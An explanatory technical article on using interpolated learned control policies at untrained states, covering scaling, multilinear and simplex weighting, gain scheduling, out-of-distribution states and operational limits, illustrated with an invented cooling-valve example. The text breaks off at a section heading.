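# Using a learned control policy at states it was not trained on: interpolation, operational limits and fallback

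## What it means to use a learned policy at a state it was not trained on

A controller repeatedly measures a physical system and acts on it to keep it where its operators want it, as a thermostat does for a room or an autopilot for an aircraft. Engineers have traditionally worked out the controller's rule by hand, but a computer can also find it through numerical optimisation or machine learning. The computer works out what to do in only a finite number of situations, and the running system will meet others. A common approach is to average the actions learned for nearby situations, giving more weight to the nearer ones, and to keep the result within the equipment's limits. How far the result can be trusted depends on where the new situation lies relative to those used in training, and on whether the equipment still behaves as it did then.

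### State, action, policy and feedback

The *state* of a system is the set of numbers that describes its condition at one moment. An *action* is what the controller then does, and a *policy* π is a rule that gives an action for each state. The controller measures the state x and applies the action u = π(x), and the system moves to a next state that depends on both x and u. *Reinforcement learning for control* (Buşoniu, de Bruin and colleagues, 2018) identifies the policy with what control engineers call a state feedback control law.

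*Feedback* means that the controller measures the effects of its earlier actions before it chooses the next one. A valve that responds to a thermometer has feedback, unlike one on a timer. The textbook *Reinforcement learning and dynamic programming using function approximators*, by Buşoniu, Babuška and colleagues, also requires the measured signal to completely describe the current state of the process. If the signal leaves out something that affects what happens next, the same reading can require different actions at different times.

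In this example, a policy controls a valve that lets cooling water into a process. The state is two numbers, the temperature and the heat load (the rate at which the process produces heat, in kilowatts). The action is the valve opening, from 0% to 100%. Training has produced the four openings below. All the numbers are invented.

| | Heat load 20 kW | Heat load 40 kW |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 60 °C | 10% | 30% |
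| Temperature 80 °C | 40% | 80% |

The valve can move by at most 5 percentage points per step, so moving from 10% to 80% takes at least fourteen steps. Strictly speaking, the valve's current position is also part of the state, because it restricts the next action. The table doesn't include the position, so the controller accounts for it when applying the limits.

### Why most states stay unvisited

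The table covers four *trained states*. With sensors that resolve 0.1 °C and 0.1 kW, the rectangle between them contains 201 × 201 = 40,401 distinguishable states, and in theory it contains infinitely many. As Buşoniu and colleagues explain in their textbook, nobody can store a distinct action for every state when the state variables are continuous, so a practical policy is generally an approximation.

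A finer table helps up to a point. In *A TinyML Reinforcement Learning Approach for Energy-Efficient Light Control*, Salem, Cuevas Perez and Rabia (2025) built a greenhouse lamp controller on a cheap microcontroller, using a table that divides light sensor readings into 64 states. Over 130 training trials, ten for each of 13 target light levels, the controller learned to settle at its targets despite disturbances. But the researchers acknowledge that every state-action pair needs its own experience, that nothing carries over to a similar state, and that the table grows exponentially with the number of variables. Adding ten levels each of temperature and humidity would turn the 64 states into 6,400.

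The number of combinations is much larger for spacecraft. *Singularity-Free Spacecraft Attitude Control Using Variable-Speed Control Moment Gyroscopes* (2016) gives the count for a craft that steers with four gyroscopes. Using eight values of one angle per gyroscope gives 8⁴ = 4,096 combinations, without counting the craft's rotation and orientation or the speeds of the wheels. At any instant, the controller would have to blend 2¹⁸ = 262,144 neighbouring designs.

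A table can also handle unvisited states by rounding to the nearest entry, as the lamp controller effectively does with its 64 bins. This works badly for the valve because, at 40 kW, the nearest entry changes from 30% to 80% as the temperature passes 70 °C. If the temperature hovered around 70 °C, the command would jump by fifty percentage points from one step to the next, which averaging avoids.

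### How one action leads to the next state

Unlike a program that sorts photographs, a controller affects its own next input. If it opens a cooling valve too little, the process warms up, and the controller must then choose an action for a warmer state that its training may not have covered.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quantifies the danger for imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy an expert. Suppose the policy errs with probability ε at the states the expert visits. If errors did not affect later states, the policy would make Tε errors on average over T steps. In the worst case, the average is on the order of T²ε, because one error can take the system to states the expert never visited, where the policy may err at every remaining step. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that means up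 to about ten errors instead of 0.1.

Some problems do reach this quadratic growth, but not all do. The total cost grows only in proportion to T if the expert could recover from any single error within a few steps and the policy keeps its low error rate at the states it visits itself. The second condition is harder to meet. Ross and colleagues meet it with an algorithm called DAgger, which runs the learned policy, records the states it reaches, has the expert supply the right action for each, retrains on everything collected so far, and repeats.

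A harsher result holds for continuous actions such as valve openings. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a smooth deterministic copy of a smooth expert can accumulate an error that grows exponentially with the number of steps, even in a plant where disturbances die out exponentially fast. An interpolated table is deterministic and nearly smooth, so the warning is relevant to it. But this is a worst-case result for a learner that has only the expert's recorded runs and does not know how the plant works. A designer who computes the four valve openings from a good model of the plant is in a better position. The paper also proves that plain copying avoids the exponential growth if the expert stabilises the plant and the recorded runs spread widely enough. This supports placing trained states across the whole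 operating range rather than only where a good controller usually keeps the plant.

### Between the trained states, outside them, and on a changed plant

It matters a good deal what kind of unvisited state the controller meets. The middle of the rectangle, at 70 °C and 30 kW, lies in the *convex hull* of the trained states, which is the set of all their weighted averages. It has trained states on every side, and the plain average of their four openings is 40%. Whether 40% is a good opening still depends on how the plant behaves between the corners. If the process liquid began to boil at 72 °C, the corners would be a poor guide to the middle.

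A state of 90 °C and 40 kW is outside the hull, since no weighted average of 60 °C and 80 °C comes to 90 °C. Using the policy there is *extrapolation*. The controller could hold the nearest learned opening, 80%, or continue the trend, but training supports neither choice. At 40 kW the opening rises by 2.5 percentage points per degree, so the trend would lead to 105%, which is impossible because the valve is fully open at 100%. The hull can also be smaller than the ranges of the separate variables suggest. If training had not included 80 °C and 40 kW, the other three states would form a triangle, and the point at 75 °C and 35 kW would lie outside it, although both readings fall within the trained ranges.

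A changed plant is harder to notice. The sensors again read 70 °C and 30 kW, but deposits have built up inside the heat exchanger, where the cooling water takes up the heat, so the same opening now removes less heat. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the heat removed is proportional to the opening and that 40% on a clean exchanger removes exactly 30 kW. Averaging the two columns of the table gives the policy's opening at 30 kW, which rises steadily from 20% at 60 °C to 60% at 80 °C.

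If fouling reduces cooling by a fifth, a 40% opening removes only 24 kW and the process warms up. The policy sets a larger opening at the higher temperature, and the process settles at 75 °C, where a 50% opening balances the heat again. Feedback has compensated for the fault, but the process runs five degrees warmer. If fouling reduces cooling by half, the process needs an 80% opening, but the largest opening in the table at this heat load is 60%. The temperature climbs past 80 °C and the state leaves the hull.

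Long before that happens, the state is *out of distribution*. Although its coordinates are familiar, it is unlike the states that the training data represent, so no evidence supports the policy's performance there. A 40% opening was good at 70 °C and 30 kW because of its effect on the temperature, and the fouling has changed that effect. A complete state signal must also include the condition of the exchanger, because that condition affects the next temperature. The designers could leave it out only because it stayed constant during training. If it is added as a third coordinate, all four trained states lie at "clean" and the present one lies at "fouled", so the point that looked central is outside the hull.

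The proof by Simchowitz and colleagues uses two plants, each stable without control and each with an expert policy that keeps it stable, but neither policy stabilises the other plant. A policy's good record on the clean exchanger is therefore weak evidence about how it will perform on the fouled one. Checking the coordinates will not reveal the change either. A detector needs additional information, such as the difference between expected and measured temperature, before a fallback controller can take over.

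### Gain scheduling, the older form of the idea

For decades, control engineers have combined solutions from several operating points, a method called *gain scheduling*. A gain is the factor by which a controller multiplies a measured error to get its correction, and one set of gains seldom suits an aircraft at every speed and altitude. Engineers therefore design a controller for each operating point and select or blend the controllers according to a measured *scheduling variable*, for instance the Mach number. In their lecture slides *Gain Scheduling*, Bernhardsson and Åström advise choosing variables that reflect changes in the system's dynamics. One of their examples is a valve whose flow is not proportional to its opening. With fixed gains, the control loop around the valve is either too slow or unstable.

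Leith and Leithead's *Survey of Gain-Scheduling Analysis & Design* describes the usual procedure for gain scheduling. Designers choose equilibrium points of the plant, approximate the plant near each point with a linear model, and design a linear controller for each model. Then they interpolate between the controllers, usually linearly. If the result performs poorly between the points, they add designs at more points until it performs acceptably. The method has long been used successfully in fields from aerospace to process control, but Leith and Leithead found few theoretical results on linear interpolation. The classical stability theory requires the system to stay near equilibrium and move slowly between operating points, and engineers who rely on it rarely calculate how slowly the system must move.

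Bernhardsson and Åström reproduce an example by Shamma and Athans that shows why this condition matters. In the example, a resonant system's resonance frequency shifts with a parameter θ between −1 and 1. The controlled system responds well, and identically, for every constant θ, but it becomes unstable when θ varies as cos(2t), as does the system without its controller. This is the reason for the rule of thumb "schedule on a slow variable," which the journal article *Gain Scheduling* (1992) discusses. In an extract from *The Control Handbook* (2017) provided by Taylor & Francis, Middleton, Graebe and colleagues raise a second concern, that while the system moves between operating points, its state need not be close to any of the equilibria the engineers designed for.

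The valve table can be read as a kind of gain schedule. The opening rises by 1.5 points per degree at 20 kW and by 2.5 at 40 kW, so the gain depends on the heat load, although nobody designed it that way. The heat load fits the rule of thumb for scheduling variables if it comes from outside and changes slowly. Temperature fits less well because it responds to the valve, and Leith and Leithead note that a schedule is harder to analyse when its variable interacts with the plant. The valve table also stores only a single opening at each entry, whereas a classical schedule stores a whole controller that an engineer has analysed near its operating point. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that finds policies by trial and reward, does not supply the missing theory. In their 2018 review, Buşoniu and colleagues called its stability largely an open question.

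To build a controller from such a table, a designer first chooses the trained states and the rule for weighting them, then keeps the weighted action within the operational limits. The designer next works out what can be proved about states between and beyond the trained ones, and then checks the finished table. The aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS X is a worked example of this check. The controller then needs a way to recognise out-of-distribution states, a fallback for those states, and rules for any retraining during operation. The designer estimates the whole system's reliability last, because it depends on all the other steps.

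## Choosing the trained states and computing the weighted action

An interpolating controller stores a list of trained states x₁, x₂, …, xₙ and a learned action uᵢ for each. At a new state x, it applies

π(x) = w₁(x)u₁ + w₂(x)u₂ + … + wₙ(x)uₙ.

The *interpolation weights* wᵢ(x) are non-negative and sum to one, and in most designs only the trained states near x have positive weights. To build the controller, a designer puts the state variables on a common scale, decides where to train, and picks a rule for finding and weighting the neighbours. For the cooling valve at 70 °C and 25 kW, different common rules turn the same four table entries into openings from 30% to 35%.

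### Scaling the coordinates

Temperature and heat load have different units, so the designer must decide how many kilowatts count as much as one degree before measuring the distance between two states. The simplest choice is to subtract the lower edge of the cell (the rectangle of trained states around the new state) from each coordinate and divide by the cell's width, so that each coordinate runs from 0 to 1. The state at 70 °C and 25 kW becomes t = (70 − 60)/20 = 0.5 and h = (25 − 20)/20 = 0.25.

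Skipping the scaling of the coordinates can cause errors that are easy to miss. One common rule weights each trained state by the inverse square of its distance, and in scaled coordinates it gives an opening of 33.3%. If the load is recorded in watts and not rescaled, the same rule gives 28.0%, because load differences of thousands of watts far outweigh temperature differences of a few degrees. At 25 kW, the command would then stay at 28.0% from 60 °C to 80 °C, so the valve would not respond to temperature changes in that range.

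The scale need not be linear. *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables* (2015), a machine learning paper, gives the example of a distance that works better when replaced by its logarithm. Its method learns a piecewise-linear rescaling of each variable together with the table entries. With this rescaling, many problems needed only two levels per variable. The problems were tasks such as deciding whether two listings describe the same business, so the finding may not carry over to a plant. But a good rescaling is worth looking for, because every extra level makes the whole table larger.

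### Deciding where to train

A third temperature would add only two trained states to the valve table, but in a grid of four variables with ten levels each, one more level of one variable would add 1,000.

Extra levels are most useful where the right action changes abruptly or where a mistake does more harm. If the process liquid boils at 72 °C, a level on each side of that temperature keeps the change inside one narrow cell. An opening that is 5 points too small at 62 °C may only let the process run slightly warm, but the same error just below the highest permitted temperature could push the process past that limit. The grid should therefore be finer near the limit, even if the policy is no more curved there.

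A designer can find the cells that need refining by comparing the table's action with the result of a separate optimisation at the same state. At the centre of the valve's cell, at 70 °C and 30 kW, the table gives 40%. If the optimisation gives 55%, and a difference of 15 points matters there, the designer adds a level and repeats the test on the smaller cells. Gain-scheduling engineers add design points in much the same way. The outermost levels should lie somewhat beyond the plant's normal operating range, because the controller has to extrapolate past them. Training at such states is usually easier in simulation than on the plant.

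### Multilinear weights

The table below gives the weights that five rules assign to the valve's four trained states at 70 °C and 25 kW. The last column is the heat load obtained by averaging the four trained loads with those weights.

| Rule | 60 °C, 20 kW (10%) | 80 °C, 20 kW (40%) | 60 °C, 40 kW (30%) | 80 °C, 40 kW (80%) | Opening | Averaged load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilinear | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 32.5% | 25.0 kW |
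| Triangles, rising diagonal | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 35% | 25.0 kW |
| Triangles, falling diagonal | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 30% | 25.0 kW |
| Inverse squared distance | 0.361 | 0.361 | 0.139 | 0.139 | 33.3% | 25.6 kW |
| Gaussian kernel | 0.366 | 0.366 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 33.1% | 25.4 kW |

Multilinear interpolation uses every corner of the cell that contains the new state. On an evenly spaced grid, finding the cell takes one division per variable. Let v be a corner whose coordinates vⱼ are each 0 or 1, and let xⱼ be the scaled coordinates of the new state. The corner's weight is a product with one factor per variable:

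w(v) = ∏ⱼ [vⱼxⱼ + (1 − vⱼ)(1 − xⱼ)].

Each factor is xⱼ if the corner is at the upper end of that variable and 1 − xⱼ if it is at the lower end. For the corner at 80 °C and 20 kW, the weight is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. Interpolating along one variable at a time gives the same weighted action. Halfway between 60 °C and 80 °C, the opening is 25% at 20 kW and 55% at 40 kW, and a quarter of the way from 25% to 55% is 32.5%.

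Averaging the trained states with these weights gives exactly the queried state, 70 °C and 25 kW (Σwᵢxᵢ = x). *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables* defines linear interpolation weights by this equation and the requirement that the weights sum to one. If the right action is a linear function of the state within the cell, interpolating with any weights that satisfy both conditions gives that action exactly.

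The conditions don't determine the weights uniquely, though. In two dimensions, they give three equations for a cell's four weights. For the valve, every non-negative solution gives an opening between 30% and 35%. The multilinear rule gives the maximum-entropy solution, which spreads the weight as evenly as the equations allow. This helps average out noise if the stored actions come from a noisy learning process.

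Multilinear interpolation also preserves order, which inverse-distance weights do not guarantee. If the stored opening rises with temperature along every cell edge that runs in the temperature direction, the interpolated opening rises with temperature everywhere inside the cell. Checking this condition for the valve takes two comparisons, 10% with 40% and 30% with 80%.

### Triangles and the choice of diagonal

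A *simplex* is the simplest solid figure in a given number of dimensions: a triangle in two, a tetrahedron in three, and in general a figure with d + 1 corners in d dimensions. That is exactly as many corners as there are equations, so the weights are unique. They are called *barycentric coordinates*, and the controller finds them by solving

λ₀x₀ + λ₁x₁ + … + λ_d x_d = x, with λ₀ + λ₁ + … + λ_d = 1.

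On a grid, the controller doesn't need to solve the equations. It sorts the scaled coordinates from largest to smallest, starts at the corner where they are all 0, and raises them to 1 one at a time in that order. The corners it visits form the simplex. Their weights are the differences between successive sorted values, with 1 added before the largest value and 0 after the smallest. *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables* gives the example of the point (0.8, 0.2, 0.3), where the corners are (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1), and their weights are 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2.

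For the valve, t = 0.5 is larger than h = 0.25, so the path goes from 60 °C and 20 kW to 80 °C and 20 kW, and then to 80 °C and 40 kW. The weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the opening is 35%. This procedure splits the cell along the diagonal on which both variables rise together. The direction of each axis is an arbitrary choice, but if the designer had measured the load downwards from 40 kW, the procedure would have split the cell along the other diagonal and the opening would have been 30%.

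The results disagree because going from 20 kW to 40 kW adds 20 percentage points to the opening at 60 °C but 40 at 80 °C. If the last entry were 60% instead of 80%, the two increases would be equal, and both triangulations and the multilinear rule would give 30%. The gap is widest at the centre of the cell, where the two diagonals give 45% and 35%. The designer can compute this gap for every cell from the stored entries alone, and a large gap suggests adding another trained state there.

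To choose the diagonal, the paper advises defining each variable so that the output rises with it, which aligns the shared diagonal with the slope of the function. The valve should open further when the process is hotter and when the load is higher, so this advice favours the rising diagonal, which gives 35%. For this table, that choice also gives the most cooling of any rule that reproduces the queried state, which is safer if overheating is the main danger.

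Triangulation also works if the trained states don't form a grid, for instance if they come from recorded runs of the plant. *On Approximate Dynamic Programming with Multivariate Splines for Adaptive Control* (2016) defines a triangulation as a division of the domain into non-overlapping simplices that meet, if at all, in a shared corner, edge or face. Without that condition, the command could jump at the border between two simplices. A popular method is Delaunay triangulation, which in two dimensions chooses triangles whose circumscribed circles have no other trained state inside. It doesn't determine which diagonal to use on a rectangular grid, because the four corners of a rectangle lie on the same circle. It also depends on distances, so the designer has to scale the coordinates first.

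### Inverse-distance and kernel weights

*Inverse-distance weighting* needs neither cells nor triangles. If dᵢ is the scaled distance from the new state to trained state i, the weight is

wᵢ = dᵢ⁻ᵖ / Σⱼ dⱼ⁻ᵖ.

At a trained state, where the distance is zero, the controller returns the stored action. A larger exponent p gives more weight to near neighbours, and according to the tutorial *Inverse distance weighting method*, most software packages use a value between 1 and 2. The squared distance from the valve's state is 0.3125 to each of the two trained states at 20 kW and 0.8125 to each of the two at 40 kW. The valve opening is 33.3% with p = 2 and would be 36.5% with p = 1.

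With p = 2, the weighted average of the trained states' loads is about 25.6 kW, although the actual load is 25 kW. In effect, the controller responds to a slightly different state from the one it measured. On the untwisted table, with 60% in the last entry, the correct opening at 70 °C and 25 kW is exactly 30% if the policy is linear, but inverse-distance weighting returns 30.6%. The opening on that table rises by one percentage point per kilowatt, so the 0.6-point error matches the shift in load.

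A more serious problem for feedback is that with p = 2 the policy becomes flat around each trained state, so the controller reacts least to changes near the states it was trained on. If the temperature rises from 60 °C to 62 °C at 20 kW, multilinear interpolation opens the valve from 10% to 13%, while inverse-distance weighting opens it only to 10.9%. *Inverse distance weighting*, a page in the documentation of the ALGLIB numerical library, describes two typical faults when the density of points is uneven, which are large flat spots and strange artefacts from distant points that carry too much weight. It reports that avoiding both by adjusting the formula is surprisingly hard. One remedy is to store the slope of the policy at each trained state as well as the action. *Shepard's method of "metric interpolation" to bivariate and multivariate interpolation* extends inverse-distance interpolation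 to match such slopes.

*Kernel* weights, which bear the names of the statisticians Nadaraya and Watson, replace the inverse distance with a smooth function K that falls off with distance:

wᵢ = K(x, xᵢ) / Σⱼ K(x, xⱼ).

A common choice is the Gaussian kernel K(x, xᵢ) = exp(−½(x − xᵢ)ᵀW(x − xᵢ)), where the matrix W scales the variables. Pan, Theodorou and Kontitsis (2015), in *Sample Efficient Path Integral Control under Uncertainty*, use a kernel of this form to model a plant and fit W to the recorded data. In the valve's scaled coordinates, W can simply be a diagonal matrix with entries 1/ℓ², where ℓ is the *bandwidth*, the distance over which a trained state has influence.

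With a bandwidth of half a cell, the opening is 33.1%. Halving the bandwidth reduces it to 25.5%, close to the plain average of the two nearest entries, and the weighted average of the trained states' power values is then only 20.4 kW. The kernel also smooths the stored actions. At 60 °C and 20 kW, where training produced an opening of 10%, the wider kernel returns 16.2%. This smoothing is useful if the learned actions are noisy, but it makes them worse if a designer computed them carefully from a good model.

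### How the cost grows with the number of variables

The choice between cells and simplices makes little difference to a controller with two state variables, which reads four entries for a cell and three for a simplex. Each further variable doubles the number of corners of a cell but adds only one corner to a simplex.

| State variables | Corners of a cell | Corners of a simplex | States in a grid with ten levels each |
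|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 100 |
| 4 | 16 | 5 | 10,000 |
| 8 | 256 | 9 | 100 million |
| 18 | 262,144 | 19 | 10¹⁸ |

An efficient multilinear program needs on the order of 2ᵈ operations, compared with d log d for the simplex method, which spends most of them on sorting. Cubic interpolation gives a smoother surface but uses 4ᵈ points. *Kernel Interpolation with Sparse Grids* (2023) calls this growth a "second curse of dimensionality" because it adds to the growth of the grid itself. The simplex method removes only this second problem. With eight variables, the controller would read nine entries at each step, but the grid would still have 100 million entries to train.

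Sparse grids, the paper's main subject, reduce the first problem by keeping only some of the full grid's points. A sparse-grid formula adds and subtracts the results of several coarser grids, so some of its weights can be negative. Cubic interpolation generally has negative weights too. This is a drawback for control because negative weights can put the result outside the range of the stored actions. With non-negative weights, an opening computed from entries between 10% and 80% always stays within that range.

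### Davies's comparison on two control tasks

*Multidimensional Triangulation and Interpolation for Reinforcement Learning* (Davies, 1996) compares the multilinear and simplex rules with a plain grid that treats each box as a single state, using two simulated tasks. In the first, a car has to stop near the top of a hill that is too steep to climb directly, so it first backs up to gain speed. The car's state is its position and velocity. In the second, an acrobot, a two-link arm with a weak motor only at the elbow, has to swing its hand up. The acrobot's state has four variables.

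Davies first computed policies from a known model of each task. He then started the car from 1,000 random states and counted the steps it took to reach the goal. On a grid with 21 levels per variable, the car needed 116 steps on average with multilinear interpolation and 118 with simplices. Without interpolation, it needed 120 steps even on a grid with 301 levels per variable, which has about 200 times as many points. The averages have an expected error of 2 steps, so the three results are about equal. The computing time was just over a second for either interpolated grid and 192 seconds for the fine one.

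The methods differed more clearly on the acrobot. Without interpolation, the calculation often failed to converge, and the best policy it produced took 26,952 steps to reach the goal. Multilinear policies took between 1,136 and 3,340 steps, depending on the grid, and simplex policies took between 1,742 and 9,613. The simplex calculation was about twice as fast as the multilinear one. A finer grid did not reliably help. The best multilinear result came from ten levels per variable, and the simplex policy took more than five times as many steps with 15 levels as with 14. Davies suspected that the positions of the cell boundaries mattered. Each acrobot test also began from the same state, so one unlucky path could distort a result. Both are reasons to test the cells individually rather than trust a uniformly finer grid.

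Interpolation helped just as much when the controller learned from its own trials. The table below gives the average number of steps after training with Q-learning, which learns a score for each action in each state without a model of the plant.

| Task | No interpolation | Multilinear | Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car on the hill, 11 levels per variable | about 175 | 119 | 122 |
| Acrobot, 15 levels per variable | over 27,000 | 1,529 | 1,727 |

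A controller choosing actions at random also took about 27,000 steps on the acrobot, so the learner without interpolation had learned almost nothing.

The two rules also have similar average errors in comparisons outside control. *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables* cites a test by Sun and Zhou on colour correction for a monitor, with three variables at nine levels each. Multilinear interpolation had an average error about 1% higher than the simplex rule, but its largest error was only 60% as large. For a controller that has to stay within limits, the worst error matters more than the average. Multilinear interpolation is therefore the sensible default for up to about four variables, where reading 16 table entries takes little computation.

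### Averaging actions or averaging scores

Davies's controllers interpolated the expected cost of reaching the goal and then chose an action, so his results are not direct evidence for averaging valve openings. Both tasks had only two available actions, full force in one direction or the other. Suppose that full thrust forwards is right at one trained state and full thrust backwards is right at its neighbour. Halfway between them, the averaged action is no thrust, which may leave the car stuck on the slope.

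Something similar could happen to the valve. Suppose it vibrates badly at openings around 40%, and training scored three openings at each of two neighbouring states. The scores are invented, and higher is better.

| Opening | Score at state A | Score at state B | Average, weights 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9 | 5 | 7.4 |
| 40% | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 6 | 8 | 6.8 |

Averaging the best actions, 30% and 50%, gives 38%, close to the worst setting. Averaging the scores and then taking the best action gives 30%. Averaging the scores requires a larger table, with one number per action at every trained state. The command is also no longer continuous, because the chosen opening jumps from 30% to 50% as the weight of state A falls below one half. At 5 percentage points per step, the valve passes through the bad range in four steps, whereas an averaged action could hold it there indefinitely.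 The ACAS X aircraft system also interpolates scores, since instructions to climb and to descend have no sensible average.

A designer with a model of the plant can store even less: a single *value* per trained state, the best total cost achievable from there. For each possible action, the controller predicts the next state, interpolates its value and adds the immediate cost. It then picks the action with the lowest sum. In *Topics in Reinforcement Learning*, Bertsekas (2023) treats the choice of representative states as a form of interpolation within this scheme. Munos and Moore give conditions under which learning with barycentric interpolation converges to the optimal values, even if the model of the plant is approximate. Their result applies to values and has no counterpart for a table of averaged actions.

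Averaging actions can also be justified mathematically in special cases. Pan and colleagues work with a class of control problems in which an exponential transform of the value, called the *desirability*, obeys a linear equation. Sums of solutions are then also solutions, which lets the researchers combine controllers learned for several tasks into a controller for a new task without collecting more data. The combined action is an average of the separate actions, weighted in proportion to the desirability of the present state under each controller rather than by distance. The linearity depends on a fixed relation between the cost of control and the uncertainty of the model. A valve table with distance-based weights doesn't meet these conditions, so its averages need testing.

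Averaging the valve openings is still reasonable if every opening between two good ones is also acceptable. Designers should check this for each pair of neighbours and store scores where it fails.

### Averaging gains or network parameters

Each trained state can also have its own feedback law, for example u = uᵢ + Kᵢ(x − xᵢ), where Kᵢ is the gain. For this law, averaging the gains and constants gives the same action as averaging the outputs, because the output is linear in both. The two methods give different actions once the controllers have memory, such as a running total of past errors. Averaging outputs then requires running every controller at once, while averaging gains requires running only one. Either blend can be unstable between two operating points even if each controller is stable at its own point.

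If the policies are neural networks, a designer could average their parameters, but this can fail badly when the networks were trained independently. For example, two networks with two hidden units each could both output their positive input x. The first uses only its first unit, whose input and output weights are 1, and its other weights are 0. The second uses only its second unit, with the same weights. In the averaged network, all four weights are 0.5, so each unit contributes 0.25x and the output is 0.5x, half the action that both original networks give.

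Rocca, Andrews and Erleben, in *Policy-space Interpolation for Physics-based Characters* (2025), avoid this by training related networks together. They work on simulated human figures for animation. After training a walking policy, they train others with a penalty for moving away from the parameters of a related policy, so that similar motions end up with similar parameters. The program can then average the parameters once in advance and evaluate one network per step, where averaging actions would require all of them. They tested random mixtures of three sets of policies:

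| Policies in the mixture | Mixtures tested | Valid |
|---|---|---|
| Walk, crouch, run | 100 | 100% |
| Walk, crouch, run, crawl, stand idle | 355 | 74.6% |
| Seven dances | 150 | 65.34% |

For upright motions, "valid" means the figure did not fall. In the second set, 77.5% of the mixtures that included crawling failed, and crawling worked only as the main component or as a small addition. In the third set, most failures involved a dance performed largely on one foot. The percentages for the second and third sets apply only to mixtures dominated by one, two or three policies, because the researchers excluded all others. They attribute success to overlap between the states that the separate policies visit in training.

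For closely related pairs of motions, averaging parameters and averaging actions gave results that looked the same. Both failed when the researchers extrapolated about 10% beyond the triangle formed by walking, crouching and running. The weights in these tests describe a style of motion and don't depend on the figure's current state, so the results are better evidence for blending compatible policies than for filling gaps in a table. Averaging parameters also saved little time, because evaluating the networks was a small part of the total. For a small controller on a physical plant, averaging actions is easier to inspect and avoids the special training.

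### Using the nearest policy without averaging

Sometimes it is better to use a single trained policy than to average several. In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation Policies from Experience and Imitation*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2016) trained a simulated five-fingered hand to pick up a rod. Starting from human demonstrations, they trained a separate feedback policy for each of ten rod angles spread over 180 degrees. At the start of each trial, the program chose the policy whose training angle was closest to the rod's actual angle and used it throughout. This succeeded in 90.8% of trials from random angles. A neural network trained to imitate these policies did worse, and a version that could not observe the rod's position succeeded in 74% of trials.

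Selecting a single policy suits this task because different rod angles call for quite different grasps, and a mixture of two grasps may not hold the rod. Choosing once per trial also avoids the sudden jumps that rounding to the nearest entry would cause in the valve, where the controller chooses again at every step. The ten policies were trained at angles close enough together that each one worked up to the edge of the range its neighbour covered, which the researchers had checked with 100 trials around each training angle. The selection used only the rod's angle, one of about 100 dimensions in the state, and the researchers had to choose that variable by hand.

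## Keeping the interpolated action within operational limits

At 70 °C and 25 kW, multilinear interpolation gives a valve opening of 32.5%. If the valve is at 20% and can move at most 5 percentage points per step, it can reach only 25% in the next step. The *requested action* from the interpolation then differs from the *applied action* sent to the plant. Some limits can never cause this difference, because an average of actions that satisfy them also satisfies them. The designer has to identify the limits that can cause it and decide what the controller should do when the requested action violates one.

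### Four kinds of limit

| Kind of limit | Invented example | Allowed actions |
|---|---|---|
| Range | The valve opens from 0% to 100% | A fixed interval |
| Rate of change | The opening changes by at most 5 points per step | An interval around the present opening |
| Combination | Two valves share a supply, so their openings may add up to at most 100% | A region in the plane of both openings |
| Later state | The process must stay below 85 °C | Depends on how the plant responds over many steps |

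For a single valve at opening p, the range and rate limits together allow openings from max(0, p − 5) to min(100, p + 5). This interval changes as the valve moves. *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions* (2025) likewise defines the general problem with a set of feasible actions that depends on the current state.

Industrial limits are often more complicated than a minimum and a maximum. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) provides nine simulated planning and control problems for testing learning algorithms. In the power plant problem, the controller switches each generator on or off and sets its output, subject to ramp limits and minimum times for staying on or off. In the blending problem, a tank must not fill and empty at the same time.

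Limits on a later state are the hardest to translate into limits on the present action. Srinivasa and Bhatia (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Co-Design and Operation of Chiller and Thermal Energy Storage*, do this for a building with a chiller of hourly capacity C and a cold store. If the demand is X, the store holds E out of a maximum E_max, and the charging efficiency is η, the chiller's load fraction a must satisfy

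max(0, (X − ηE)/C) ≤ a ≤ min(1, (X + (E_max − E)/η)/C).

The lower bound ensures that the chiller and the store together meet the demand, and the upper bound keeps the store from overflowing. Both bounds cover only the present hour. In a simulated year with a chiller capacity of 700 kWh and a store of 1,500 kWh, a policy that always took the cheapest allowed action emptied the store too early and failed to meet demand during 104 hours. The learned policy met demand in every hour under the same bounds. Showing that the state will stay within its limits over many steps therefore requires a separate argument about the plant's future behaviour.

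### When a weighted average stays within the limits

A set is *convex* if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its members. Intervals are convex, and so is any region that linear inequalities define. Suppose a limit has the form a·u ≤ b, and every stored action uᵢ satisfies it. Then

a·(Σwᵢuᵢ) = Σwᵢ(a·uᵢ) ≤ Σwᵢb = b.

The inequality requires non-negative weights, and the last step requires weights that sum to one. Any closed convex set is the intersection of such linear limits, so the result holds for every closed convex set. For example, if the two valves that share a supply have stored openings of (70%, 30%) and (20%, 60%), the openings in any weighted average of the two pairs also add up to at most 100%.

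The argument also assumes that the same limits apply at every state used, which isn't true of the valve's rate limit. From 20%, the valve can only reach openings between 15% and 25%, and none of the four stored openings (10%, 40%, 30% and 80%) is in that range.

Even when a limit varies with the state, the averaged action stays within it if the allowed *pairs* of state and action form a convex set and the weights also reproduce the present state (Σwᵢxᵢ = x). The same proof then applies to the pairs. The chiller's allowed pairs form a convex set because each bound is linear in demand, stored energy and load fraction taken together. An interpolated table for that chiller would therefore respect the hourly bounds everywhere between its trained states, provided it used multilinear or simplex weights rather than inverse-distance ones.

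The interpolated opening also stays within the valve's rate limit if the designer adds the valve's current position as a third state variable and stores only openings within 5 points of that position. This makes the table larger.

### Three averages that break a limit

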